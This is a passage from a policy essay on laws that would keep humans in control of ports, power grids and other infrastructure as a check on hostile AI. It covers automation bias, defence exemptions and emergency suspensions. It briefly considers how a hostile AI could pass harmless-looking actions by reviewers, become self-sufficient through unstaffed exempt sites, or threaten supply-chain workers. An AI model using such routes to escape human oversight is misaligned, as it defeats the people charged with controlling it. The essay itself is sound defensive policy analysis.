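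The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, had already tried again with SB 1011, which covered electricity and gas companies. An early version had probably the best legal description of a nominal operator so far. According to GovBuddy's *SB 1011* (2026), that version required reviewers to have relevant expertise, enough time and information, and "unimpeded authority" to reject the AI's output without suffering for it. It also forbade workflows and performance targets that made rejection impractical, and required companies to employ enough people that review was not "rendered nominal by understaffing". Amendments in May 2026 removed this language and left the details to the state's utilities regulator. Ten days later McNerney moved the bill to the inactive file.

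Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act has become law but doesn't yet apply. It covers high-risk AI, including systems that serve as safety components in electricity, gas, water, heating and road traffic. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it with a stop button or similar control. These requirements apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", and the article has no rule on where overseers sit or how many systems each may cover. Remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, is the only use for which it requires people to confirm a result before anyone acts on it. Two people must verify each match separately, with exceptions for police and border authorities.

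These obligations were due to start in August 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that an amendment in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The amendment also clarified that AI which only assists users or improves performance isn't automatically a safety component if its failure would endanger nobody. This makes sense for preventing accidents, but people might still come to depend completely on a system that isn't dangerous, such as one that runs a water company's entire maintenance schedule.

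American states have passed various laws that require human review of decisions about individuals. Khan (2026), in *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age?*, finds that the weakest are laws such as Virginia's, which requires "human involvement" in important criminal justice decisions. Some bills exempt a company from disclosing its use of AI if a person has reviewed the result, so even a glance can serve as "an escape clause". Washington requires a physician to review any algorithmic decision that would deny a healthcare benefit. Texas prohibits insurers from using algorithms to deny such benefits, and an Illinois bill lists nursing tasks that AI may not perform.

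Laws that reserve a task for people are easier to enforce than laws that demand "meaningful" review, because an inspector only has to establish who did it. But many decisions in a port or a power grid can't wait a day for a person, as an insurance decision can wait for a doctor, so legislators would have to reserve fewer of them.

| | Location | Workload | Information | Power to stop | Can the system proceed alone? |
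|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO code | Ship or land | Several ships per centre | Required | Required | Yes |
| Article 14 | No rule | No rule | Required where proportionate | Required where proportionate | Yes, except for biometric identification |
| SB 833 (failed) | No rule | One employee is enough | Real-time monitoring | Can refuse approval | Only if approval is too disruptive |
| SB 1246 | US for remote drivers only | Enough staff to respond at once | Awareness of each car's situation | Required | Yes |

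### Whether people catch machine errors

An approval rule achieves little if people approve whatever the machine proposes. The tendency to rely too much on a machine's output is called automation bias, and the best recent experiments on it come from medicine.

Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

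Training may not solve the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning*, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who had 20 hours of training in using AI. Doctors given chatbot advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases scored 73% on diagnosis, while those given advice without the errors scored 85%. Under Article 14, suppliers are supposed to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, but these doctors already knew more about AI than most overseers will.

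Better AI can make people less careful. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua gave 181 professional recruiters AI advice of varying quality. Recruiters with better AI put in less effort and judged applications less accurately than those with worse AI. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to help when the person was better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better.

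Operators may also lose the skill to do the work themselves. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish clinics who began using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share in which doctors found a growth fell from 28.4% before the clinics introduced it to 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time.

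People in ports and power stations would probably catch a smaller share of errors than the doctors did. The doctors faced wrong advice in a quarter or half of cases, while a good industrial system might make one serious error in many thousands of actions, and people are more likely to miss things that are rare. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) had volunteers search cluttered images for tools, and the volunteers missed 7% of them when half the images contained one but 30% when only one in a hundred did. A hostile AI could also choose actions that looked harmless, whereas no system in these experiments was trying to get past a reviewer.

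The law can make operators more likely to catch errors by changing the conditions they work in. *Automation bias in the AI Act* finds that the Act's focus on suppliers doesn't adequately address design and working context as causes of the bias. For example, a crane manufacturer can put a warning in the manual, but the port decides whether an operator has 20 seconds or four for each lift. Regulators could also insert fake errors into the work, as some airports do with images of weapons in baggage scanners, so that operators see errors often enough to notice the real ones.

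Operators' failure to spot errors matters most while an AI's hostility is still hidden. Once the AI openly acts against human interests, even operators who miss errors can refuse to approve anything.

### A definition without the gaps

A mandate could close the five gaps with wording like this:

> For each function listed in this law, a qualifying operator is a person who:
>
> 1. works at the facility, or in a control room in the same country whose staff can reach the facility within 30 minutes and operate it by hand;
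> 2. covers no more machines than one person can check individually, as the regulator determines by testing operators at normal working speed;
> 3. sees readings from instruments that the controlled system cannot alter, and is trained to interpret them;
> 4. can stop each machine through a circuit independent of that system, and cannot lose pay or position for doing so in good faith; and
> 5. approves each action before the machine takes it or, if the regulator finds that actions come too fast for this, renews the machine's permission to run at least once an hour. Without approval or renewal, the machine must stop safely.

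Hourly renewal is meant for systems that must act faster than people can approve each action. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* gives the example of balancing a power grid, where software has to act within milliseconds. Renewal is weaker than approval because an AI can do a lot of damage in an hour, but the system still stops within the hour if the staff walk out. The regulator decides when renewal can replace approval, so an operator can't avoid approval by calling it disruptive, as an agency could have done under SB 833.

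The wage cost is fairly easy to estimate. Suppose a port has 30 cranes that can each make 30 lifts an hour, and that filling one post around the clock takes five people at $100,000 each. A single post overseeing all the cranes costs $500,000 a year. If a proper check takes 20 seconds, the definition requires one post for every six cranes, which means five posts and 25 people, at $2.5 million. A driver for every crane would cost $15 million. Closing the workload gap therefore adds $2 million a year to the cost of a single nominal post, but the total is still far less than the cost of manual driving.

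If the cranes work half the time, the port makes about 3.9 million lifts a year, and the 25 operators add about 63 cents to the cost of each lift. Faster cranes wouldn't reduce this, because every lift would still need 20 seconds of an operator's attention. If the cranes were twice as fast, the port would need 50 operators. As automation made the rest of the lift cheaper, the operators would account for a growing share of its cost.

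Separate instruments and stop circuits would raise the price of each crane, and fitting them to old cranes would probably cost more than including them in new ones. Staff would also have to practise driving by hand, which would take cranes out of automatic service for a few hours at a time.

Mistakes and absences would also cost the port money. Six cranes would stand still whenever an operator fell ill without a replacement. One spare operator on every shift would cover most of these absences for another $500,000 a year. The spares wouldn't help in a strike, and any arrangement that kept the cranes moving without the operators would remove the chokepoint.

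## Exemptions for defence and national security

Most safety laws exempt the armed forces from the start, and a law requiring human operators would probably do the same. Even if it defined "human operator" without any gaps, it might not apply to a naval dockyard or the power plant on an army base. Owners of civilian infrastructure could then avoid the rule by presenting their facilities as military.

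### What existing laws leave out

The European Union's AI Act doesn't cover AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The SOLAS convention, the main treaty on ship safety, excludes "ships of war and troopships". The Chicago Convention of 1944, which underlies international aviation law, applies "only to civil aircraft" and treats aircraft in military, customs or police service as state aircraft.

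Governments don't want foreign inspectors aboard their submarines, and a navy has to accept risks that would be unreasonable on a ferry. The EU also had little choice but to exempt defence and national security, because its treaties leave national security to the member states. The countries with the largest armed forces might never sign a treaty that binds those forces.

The word "exclusively" keeps the AI Act's exclusion fairly narrow. According to the Act's preamble, a company that sells the same system to an army and a power company has to comply, and a military system comes under the Act if someone later uses it for civilian work. An exclusion for anything "related to defence" would exempt many more systems.

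### How an exemption spreads

In the first step, a military user automates something the law forbids everyone else to automate. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has built a 55-metre ship called Defiant with no space for a crew. Nobody could put a qualifying operator on board even if a later law required one.

In the second step, the government classes shared infrastructure as defence. Armed forces buy electricity, store data and ship cargo, often through the same facilities as everyone else. Suppose a port handles a million containers a year, including 20,000 for the military. If the law exempts any port that the military uses, the owner can remove every crane driver, even though 98% of the containers are civilian. If the law exempts only military cargo, the owner still has to employ drivers for the rest and will probably have them handle the military containers too.

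The United States has already begun to give data centres this status. An executive order of May 2025 told the energy secretary to start designating AI data centres at or linked to Energy Department sites as "critical defense facilities", where appropriate. It also classed their power supply as defence infrastructure. The designation is meant to protect their electricity and doesn't exempt anyone from staffing rules. But if Congress later required human operation and exempted defence facilities, some of the data centres most important to AI might already qualify for the exemption.

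In the third step, the proven system enters civilian use, as nuclear reactors did. The reactor at the first full-scale nuclear power plant in the United States, in Shippingport, Pennsylvania, grew out of a Navy project to power an aircraft carrier. Pressurised-water reactors, the type the Navy had developed for its submarines, now produce most of the world's nuclear electricity.

Civilian regulators can still block the third step. The US Air Force's Global Hawk, a drone with roughly the wingspan of an airliner, first flew in 1998. Airliners still carry two pilots because aviation authorities decide separately about passenger flights and aren't bound by a military flight record.

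Even if a regulator keeps the rules in place for civilian sites, exempt sites shorten the time needed to convert civilian ones to run without human control, because the armed forces have already tested the equipment and trained the installers. Rival states would then have less time to notice a secret conversion and respond.

### A faster licence for military reactors

The third step is furthest along for nuclear reactors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulates commercial reactors, but the energy and defence departments can authorise some of their own, such as demonstration projects and defence facilities (American Nuclear Society, *NRC proposed rule for licensing reactors authorized by DOE, DOD*, 2026). A company that has built a reactor on a military base still needs an NRC licence to sell the same design to a civilian customer.

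In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to create a faster route for approving reactor designs that the Department of Defense or the Department of Energy had tested and shown to work safely. The NRC was to review only new risks, not those the departments had already addressed. The NRC's *NRC Reviews of Reactor Designs Previously Authorized by U.S. Department of Energy* (2026), a proposed rule published in April, sets out how this would work.

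A company with a novel design can currently demonstrate its safety features through analysis, tests and experience, or by testing a prototype. The proposal would also let it cite an earlier authorisation by one of the departments, together with successful tests. The company would have to show which NRC requirements the earlier work satisfies and account for any changes in the design, the site or the hazards. The NRC would then not repeat earlier technical reviews of the same issues.

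Perkins Coie's *NRC Proposes Accelerated Licensing Pathway for DOE and DOW Authorized Reactor Designs* (2026) points to the small reactors that the Army and Air Force want to buy. Data from those reactors could speed up a civilian licence for the same design, so the armed forces would in effect be the first to buy and test it.

Opponents including NIRS (2026), an anti-nuclear group, argue that the proposal speeds up licensing by changing the safety standard. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), which promotes new reactors, supports the aim of building on earlier federal work. Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors* (2026) emphasises that an earlier authorisation would not replace the NRC's own review. That seems right on paper, but how much the NRC rechecks will depend on guidance and staffing.

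The proposal concerns design safety and doesn't mention staffing, but it would affect staffing through Part 53, the new licensing rules that relax operator requirements for plants that can survive an accident without human action. Suppose a reactor runs on an Army base for five years with three people on site and nobody has to intervene. Its manufacturer could cite that record to show that a civilian version qualifies for the relaxed requirements.

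The route would also be permanent. Another of Trump's orders requires the NRC to put conditional expiry dates on many of its new regulations, but the agency concluded that the regulation creating this route is exempt because it concerns permits.

### American policy on military autonomy

Most military policy on human control concerns weapons. The Pentagon's main rule is Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), allows weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action, but requires senior officials to review most of them before development and again before use. Commanders and operators must also be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment".

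The directive doesn't define that phrase. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), Tan recalls that in 2016 American diplomats called it deliberately flexible, because the right amount of judgment depends on the weapon and the situation. Tan also finds the boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons unclear. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group" that a person has chosen, such as a particular formation of tanks. If a commander sends a swarm of drones after such a formation and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive, the directive doesn't make clear whether the drones may hunt for individual tanks that seem to have belonged to it.

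CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition covers the wrong thing. The software that combines sensor data, picks targets and assigns drones to them increasingly makes the decision to strike, but people picture a drone when they read the definition. CSIS would count that software as a weapon too. A provision from the House Armed Services Committee would similarly extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

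Ports have the same problem. A law could require a driver for every crane but not cover the scheduling software that decides which containers move, in what order and onto which ship.

In June 2026 President Trump ordered the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) required the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons, within 90 days and to review it every year. The deadline passed in early September, and the Pentagon appears not to have published a new version. Senator Ruben Gallego had sent Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth questions about the rewrite, including whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had any staff dedicated to limiting civilian harm, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

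On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). It is supposed to start operating by October 2027. Creating it requires an act of Congress, but if Congress doesn't pass one, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to a memo quoted in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The command's mission includes working with industry to build unmanned systems quickly and cheaply. It would therefore have an interest in drone factories that run with as few people as possible, and its four-star commander could argue for exempting them from rules requiring human control.

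The Senate Armed Services Committee has tried to put some limits into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the committee's draft of the annual defence bill, completed on 10 June. The draft would require autonomous systems to let operators supervise them, intervene and fall back on manual control, and would require the Pentagon to keep records of failures and near misses. It would also bar AI from making any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. In the same draft, the committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The testing office that would check these systems faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

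The provisions then stalled over unrelated disputes. Democrats blocked the Senate's bill in July over the war in Iran. Chantelle Lee's *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (2026) reported that the House passed its own version by 216 votes to 212, with a plan to attach a disputed voting law. In late October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) was still urging Congress to include such limits in the final bill.

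None of this governs who must run a base's power plant, a military port or a factory that makes drones. The debate over weapons shows how armed forces treat rules about human control in general, but a country could follow Directive 3000.09 and still remove every person from its military supply chain.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the Pentagon on terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the Pentagon told its AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their products. Anthropic refused, arguing among other things that its models weren't reliable enough to control weapons without people.

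On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) reports that Hegseth then directed the Pentagon to label the company a supply-chain risk and bar defence contractors from working with it. Anthropic sued. By April one federal court had temporarily blocked the measures against it, while another had left a related measure in effect for the time being.

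A Pentagon spokesman had said that the department didn't want weapons that operate without human involvement. If that was true, the two sides disagreed less about autonomous weapons than about whether a supplier may set conditions on them. The Pentagon's objection to such conditions is partly persuasive, since voters can't remove a company's chief executive. But if the only written limit is an undefined phrase, a supplier that insists on a clearer limit is filling a gap left by Congress.

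The June order turned the Pentagon's position into general policy. It bars companies from being able to "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that the armed forces rely on. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) describes the order as ending contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, although the text applies only to those that have done so repeatedly. The order also requires military AI to be "controllable", meaning that someone can monitor and correct it. It is therefore meant to let commanders, but not the maker, stop a system.

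This is a bad precedent for relying on companies to keep humans in control of infrastructure voluntarily. If a supplier of power-plant software insisted on an operator's approval for each action, the Pentagon could treat that as a restriction on the software's use. A legal requirement would be harder to dismiss, because the order directs agencies to follow the law.

### What is known about China

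China has published much less about its military policy. At United Nations talks in 2018, it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but it defined them so narrowly that few armies would want a weapon that met the definition. Among other things, the weapon had to be impossible to stop once started and able to expand its own abilities beyond what people expected. In 2022, China proposed separating "unacceptable" autonomous weapons from "acceptable" ones that people can still control. This position would allow nearly every autonomous weapon that China or the United States is known to be building.

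Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that people should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, and Trump and Xi reportedly reached a broader understanding in 2026. The White House's June order accuses America's competitors of using military AI with "little regard for appropriate human oversight", but gives no evidence.

China's policy of "military-civil fusion" matters more for infrastructure. It encourages the armed forces and civilian industry to share technology and facilities, which makes the second step of the spread easy. An exemption for defence sites might cover a large part of Chinese industry, and foreign governments would struggle to tell which part.

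### Whether armed forces defect first

Hendrycks and colleagues expect armed forces to be the least able to resist handing control to AI. The war in Ukraine offers some support for this view. According to CSIS, drones carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides. Many of them need a continuous link to a human operator, which the enemy can often jam, but a drone that finds its own target can keep working when the link fails. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that some senior American officials think the United States may have to develop such weapons if its competitors do.

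Even so, CSIS says a typical strike by one small drone involves three to six people. It says nobody has fielded a drone that does everything by itself, but later describes Russia as already fielding "fully autonomous systems". Tan concludes that the United States probably hasn't authorised any fully autonomous offensive weapon, and describes weapons that forces operate with more human control than the technology requires.

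Nuclear launch is the clearest case against the claim. In an American missile launch control centre, two officers have to turn their keys together, and a launch normally needs a second pair of officers in another centre to do the same. Engineers could have automated this decades ago, and the pressure to act quickly is enormous because a missile takes only about half an hour to arrive, but officers still turn the keys. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to retaliate if an attack killed its leaders. According to former Soviet officials, the government considered making it fully automatic but left the final step to a few officers in a bunker.

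A launch does depend on these officers, but they cost little and don't slow routine work, because nobody launches missiles routinely. A country that removed them would also bear the consequences of a false alarm itself. By contrast, a human operator at a port slows every lift, and the harm from removing the operator is remote and shared with the whole world. Nuclear launch therefore shows that armed forces can keep people in place when they fear a machine's mistakes, but it is weak evidence of what they would do to save money.

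In more ordinary cases, armed forces have gone back to relying more on people. In 2003 American Patriot missile batteries in Iraq shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. A Pentagon advisory board found that the batteries had been operating largely automatically and recommended more involvement by their crews. The US Navy designed its Littoral Combat Ship for a core crew of 40, then raised this to 50 because the sailors were overworked. Warships need spare people to fight fires and repair damage, and a base's power plant might need them for the same reason.

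Armed forces will probably automate first at the front, where people die and radio links fail. Behind the front, they have less reason to automate than a private company does, because they don't lose customers to cheaper rivals and usually value being able to keep operating after an attack. Autonomous drones alone can't make AI self-sufficient, because they need factories, fuel and chips, but they could help a hostile AI threaten the people who run that supply chain.

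### Narrower exemptions

A mandate could list exempt sites by name instead of exempting everything done for defence. India used such a list in 2006, when it agreed to open 14 of its 22 nuclear power reactors, built or under construction, to international inspection and kept the other eight outside. A staffing law could keep the list secret from the public but show it to a committee of the legislature. Adding a port would then require a decision that the committee could question, so it would be harder to exempt one unnoticed than under a broad reading of the word "defence".

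The list also needs a limit on what it covers in total. A few unstaffed radar stations do little harm, but a group of exempt sites that together made chips, built robots and generated power could keep an AI running without people, even if each exemption looked reasonable by itself. The law could forbid the government from exempting all three kinds of site at once, and could require an exempt power plant to take on qualifying operators before it sold electricity to civilian customers.

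Each exemption should expire. The June order contains a good model. It lets agencies keep working with a supplier that breaks the order's policy, but only for up to a year at a time, and the agency head must report each case in writing within 30 days and can't delegate the job. A general who had to sign for an unstaffed port every year would need a better reason than convenience. Wartime needs don't justify a permanent exemption, because the rule can be suspended temporarily.

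Secrecy makes exemptions hard to check. When asked in 2023 which weapons had gone through the review that Directive 3000.09 requires, the Pentagon said it could not comment on any particular system, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the review blocks any weapons.

Confidential inspection could help here. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a country can cover sensitive equipment, put away papers and log off its computers before inspectors enter, and can let them choose at random which rooms to see. Inspectors of a staffing rule would need to see even less. They could watch a crane stop when its operator withholds approval, and they would not have to learn what is in the container. A government might accept inspections by its own cleared staff long before it accepted them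 by a rival's, so at first they would do more to make its own military follow the rule than to reassure other countries.

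## Suspending the rules in war and emergency

A government that wants a port to run without crews for a few months can suspend the staffing rule and restore it afterwards, instead of exempting the port permanently. Governments have often suspended labour and safety rules this way, and most of the rules came back. But those suspensions usually changed how long people worked or who did the work, and ending them didn't require putting people back into a system that engineers had rebuilt to run without them.

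### Who can lift a rule

An emergency law has to settle who declares the emergency, which rules they may lift, how long the suspension lasts and who can end it. Under the American National Emergencies Act of 1976, the president declares an emergency, which activates powers in many other laws. The emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. Congress can vote to end it sooner, but the president can veto that decision. Presidents have renewed dozens of emergencies, including one over Iran from 1979.

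Britain's Civil Contingencies Act of 2004 is stricter. Emergency regulations lapse after 30 days, Parliament has to approve them within seven, and they can't ban strikes. But during the pandemic, ministers relied instead on public health laws with weaker checks, so the Act's limits didn't apply.

Regulators can often lift their own rules without any of this. The table compares three recent American cases with Ukraine's labour law.

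| Rule | Who lifted it | First term | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| US truckers' driving hours, 2020 | Road safety agency | 30 days | 31 months |
| US nuclear workers' hours, 2020 | Nuclear regulator, plant by plant | 60 days | Into 2021 |
| Ukrainian labour law, 2022 | Parliament | Until martial law ends | Still lifted |
| US coastal shipping law, 2026 | Homeland security department, at the military's request | 60 days | Almost 11 months, to February 2027 |

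### The Second World War

The United States and Britain both relaxed limits on working hours to get more work from the workers they had. Many American states that capped women's factory hours let war plants exceed the caps under temporary permits or laws. Most of the caps returned after the war. In February 1943 President Roosevelt ordered a minimum working week of 48 hours where labour was short, though most employers still owed overtime pay after 40. President Truman revoked the order in August 1945, about two weeks after Japan announced its surrender. The average factory week fell from about 45 hours in 1944 to about 40 in 1946.

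British munitions factories ran seven days a week after the retreat from Dunkirk in 1940, and many people worked 70 hours or more. Exhausted workers produced less, and the government began cutting hours within months. It had also banned most strikes in July 1940, and it lifted the ban only in August 1951, after a failed prosecution of striking dockers.

An earlier British case is closer to a human-operation mandate, because it concerned who could run a machine. In the First World War, unions let less skilled workers, many of them women, do jobs reserved for skilled engineers. In return, the government promised to restore the old rules. A 1919 law required employers to restore them within two months and keep them for a year. Many women lost their jobs as a result. Parliament made a similar promise in 1942. Restoration was possible in 1919 partly because plenty of skilled men still knew the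 work.

### Truckers and reactor crews in the pandemic

American truckers can normally drive for up to 11 hours within a 14-hour working day, and then need 10 hours off. On 13 March 2020 the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) lifted the limits for drivers carrying emergency supplies. It renewed and modified the suspension many times before letting it lapse on 15 October 2022.

When FMCSA extended the suspension in May 2022, one reason it gave was that truckers were still making substantial use of it. That is a poor reason, because companies will use any relief that saves them money. The agency later asked the public whether carriers were using the suspension as intended. According to CDLLife, a trucking news site, many small carriers and livestock haulers wanted to keep it, but the American Trucking Associations asked for it to end because its members worried that others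 would use it to get around the normal limits. Companies that don't need a suspension can therefore help to end it.

Land Line's *COVID-19 emergency declaration ends* (2022) reports that the agency knew of only two crashes involving drivers working under the suspension, neither serious. An association of independent truckers argued that this showed drivers could handle more flexible hours permanently. The count is hard to interpret without the number of miles driven, but the operator of a port that ran without crews for a year and had no accidents could make the same argument.

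The agency then made future suspensions harder. Its 2023 rule cut automatic relief in regional emergencies from 30 days to 14 and excluded strikes and driver shortages from the definition of an emergency (Safety+Health's *FMCSA final rule scales back scope of regulatory relief during emergencies*). Automatic relief now covers only driving hours, because the agency presumes its other safety rules should stay in force (FMCSA's *Clarification to the Applicability of Emergency Exemptions* (2023)). In January 2026, the agency proposed going back to 30 days.

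Workers in important safety and security jobs at nuclear plants can normally work up to 72 hours in any seven days. From late March 2020, the NRC let plants apply individually for a looser limit of 86 hours, with at least six days off in any 30. It called these permissions exemptions, but they were waivers, since each freed only the plant that applied for it.

Power Magazine's *Seven Nuclear Plants Get COVID-19–Related NRC Work-Hour Exemptions* reports that the NRC answered the first seven plants' requests within three days. Six were refuelling or about to start, which is when a plant needs the most labour. A plant had to show that the pandemic had affected its staffing, but NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About COVID-19 Part 26 Work Hour Control Exemption* explains that the plant didn't need a confirmed infection on site. The NRC kept the power to withdraw any exemption. Its own review,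 *NRR Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) Public Health Emergency Response* (2021), counted about 200 pandemic exemptions of all kinds, including one that staff approved by telephone before they could finish the letter.

The normal limits came back, but they may become easier to lift. The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a rule proposed in June, would let plants use alternative limits for up to 60 days without applying when an event such as a storm or an epidemic forces staff to stay on site. Plants would also stop sending the regulator yearly reports on fatigue and waivers, though inspectors could still see the records. The NRC argues that waivers have been rare and are declining. It does not appear to have issued a final rule yet.

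### Ukraine under martial law

Ukraine declared martial law on 24 February 2022, the day Russia launched its full-scale invasion. Three weeks later, parliament let employers raise the working week from 40 hours to 60 and suspend parts of collective agreements. In July it restricted the 60-hour week to critical infrastructure, so most workers got the normal limit back while the war continued.

Another law, in force since August 2022, lets firms with up to 250 employees agree contracts with individual workers that depart from much of the labour code. Its supporters had proposed it before the invasion, and after unions objected, legislators limited it to the period of martial law. The war continues and parliament keeps renewing martial law, usually for 90 days at a time, so nobody knows yet whether employers will give up these freedoms when martial law ends. A law allowing zero-hours contracts,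 passed the same summer, has no expiry date.

None of these laws removed people from the controls. Repair crews in Ukraine have had to rebuild substations repeatedly after missile strikes, and the country has no machines that could do this work. The pandemic rules also assumed that drivers and reactor operators would keep working. These cases are good evidence about whether limits on working hours return after being suspended, but weak evidence about what a government would do if machines could replace the workers.

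### American coastal shipping in 2026

The Jones Act of 1920 requires ships that carry cargo between American ports to be American-built, American-owned and American-crewed. The Department of Homeland Security can waive this requirement at the military's request, but only to address "an immediate adverse effect on military operations", according to the US Maritime Administration's page *Domestic Shipping*. Other waivers can last 45 days at most. The shipping lawyer Charlie Papavizas, in *Jones Act Waivers Again*, judged that these limits had left "almost no tool at all".

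The government used the military route anyway. On 17 March 2026, with the war in Iran disrupting oil supplies, it opened coastal trade in many commodities to foreign ships for 60 days. It has since extended the waiver three times, most recently until 14 February 2027. *Jones Act Waiver Extended Another 90 Days* (Schuler, 2026) calls it the longest waiver in the law's history. A waiver for Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria in 2017 lasted ten days.

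The terms became stricter in August, after shipbuilders and their allies in Congress complained. A company now has to apply for each voyage, the Maritime Administration checks whether an American ship is available, and the Pentagon decides. Administration figures in MarineLink's *White House to Extend Jones Act Shipping Waiver* (2026) show about 300 waivers under the blanket terms, or roughly 60 a month, and about 48 under the new ones, or fewer than 20 a month. Some analysts expected the waiver policy to lower petrol prices by only pennies a gallon.

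The Offshore Marine Service Association, which represents American operators, told Schuler that details of approved voyages often appear weeks or months after the cargo has moved. The government has to publish a voyage report within 48 hours, but under a bulletin from the customs agency, CBP, the 48 hours begin only when the report arrives. A staffing suspension would have to be published before a port sent its crews home.

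Foreign ships also have crews, so the waiver kept people in shipping, but it has lasted long enough to affect investment. The association argues that each extension shows investors that the market for American ships can vanish at an official's whim. Owners who believe this will order fewer ships and train fewer sailors, which would make the old rule more expensive to restore.

### Whether suspended rules return

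The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that government power works like a ratchet, growing in a crisis and shrinking afterwards, but not all the way back. Officials and businesses that benefit from the new powers defend them, and the public gets used to them. For example, the United States began withholding income tax from wages in 1943 to help pay for the war, and still does. Higgs was mainly writing about governments gaining powers, not lifting restrictions such as staffing rules. His argument still applies, because a port that saved money by operating without crews would lobby against restoring the rule.

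Several of these cases count against the ratchet if it means that emergency measures never fully recede. Truckers and nuclear workers got their old limits back, the 48-hour order ended with the war, and even Britain's strike ban eventually ended. Higgs's claim that something usually remains holds up better. In 1947, as an American wartime law against strikes was expiring, Congress gave the president a permanent power to seek court orders that delay major strikes by 80 days. The NRC's proposal would similarly turn an improvised emergency procedure into a standing one.

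The limits on hours were also easy to restore, because the truckers still had their trucks and licences and their employers only had to change the schedule.

### Why people are harder to bring back

Suppose a port dismisses 100 crane operators when the government suspends the rule. Each year, the port loses 30% of those still available to return, as they retire, move away or settle into other jobs. After six months, 84 could come back, but after three years only 34 could. If the port can train 20 operators a year, filling the gap would take about ten months after a six-month suspension and more than three years after a three-year one. It may take longer still, because experienced operators do much of the training.

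In August 1981 President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 air traffic controllers who had gone on strike illegally. Supervisors, military controllers and people who hadn't joined the strike ran a reduced service, but the government needed about a decade to rebuild the workforce, even though it had wanted to replace the controllers from the start. A port owner who preferred to run without crews would probably take longer to rebuild them.

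Operators who stay also lose their skills. An American reactor operator has to work at least five 12-hour shifts or seven 8-hour shifts every quarter to keep an active licence. Anyone who falls short has to work 40 hours under supervision before taking the controls again. If operators need this after missing a few shifts, they would need much more after two years away from the controls.

The controls may disappear as well. An owner who expects the suspension to last will stop maintaining the cabs and order new cranes without them. Putting controls back is slow. After a collision killed ten sailors on the destroyer USS John S. McCain in 2017, investigators criticised its touchscreen controls. Two years later the US Navy decided to return to mechanical throttles, and had to refit its ships one by one. A port would also have to take each crane out of service during the work, which would give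 the owner another reason to ask for the suspension to be extended.

Suspending a rule can also remove the people who would defend it. Crane operators who no longer work at the port after a suspension can't strike there or report violations, and their union loses members and dues.

### Suspension in a crisis between rivals

A government is most likely to lift a human-operation mandate during a confrontation with another state. The army may call up crane operators and engineers while ports must move military cargo day and night, and some workers may refuse to stay near likely targets. Automation would ease all of these problems. Ministers will also worry that the other side has already automated. A crisis could easily push their trust in the rival below the 60% needed to keep the agreement in the earlier stag hunt.

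The suspension would then alarm the rival, which couldn't tell whether it was temporary or permanent. A country could also convert its facilities openly during a suspension, then bring its crews back but keep the equipment. If it later cheated in secret, its rival would have less time to respond because the conversion would already be done.

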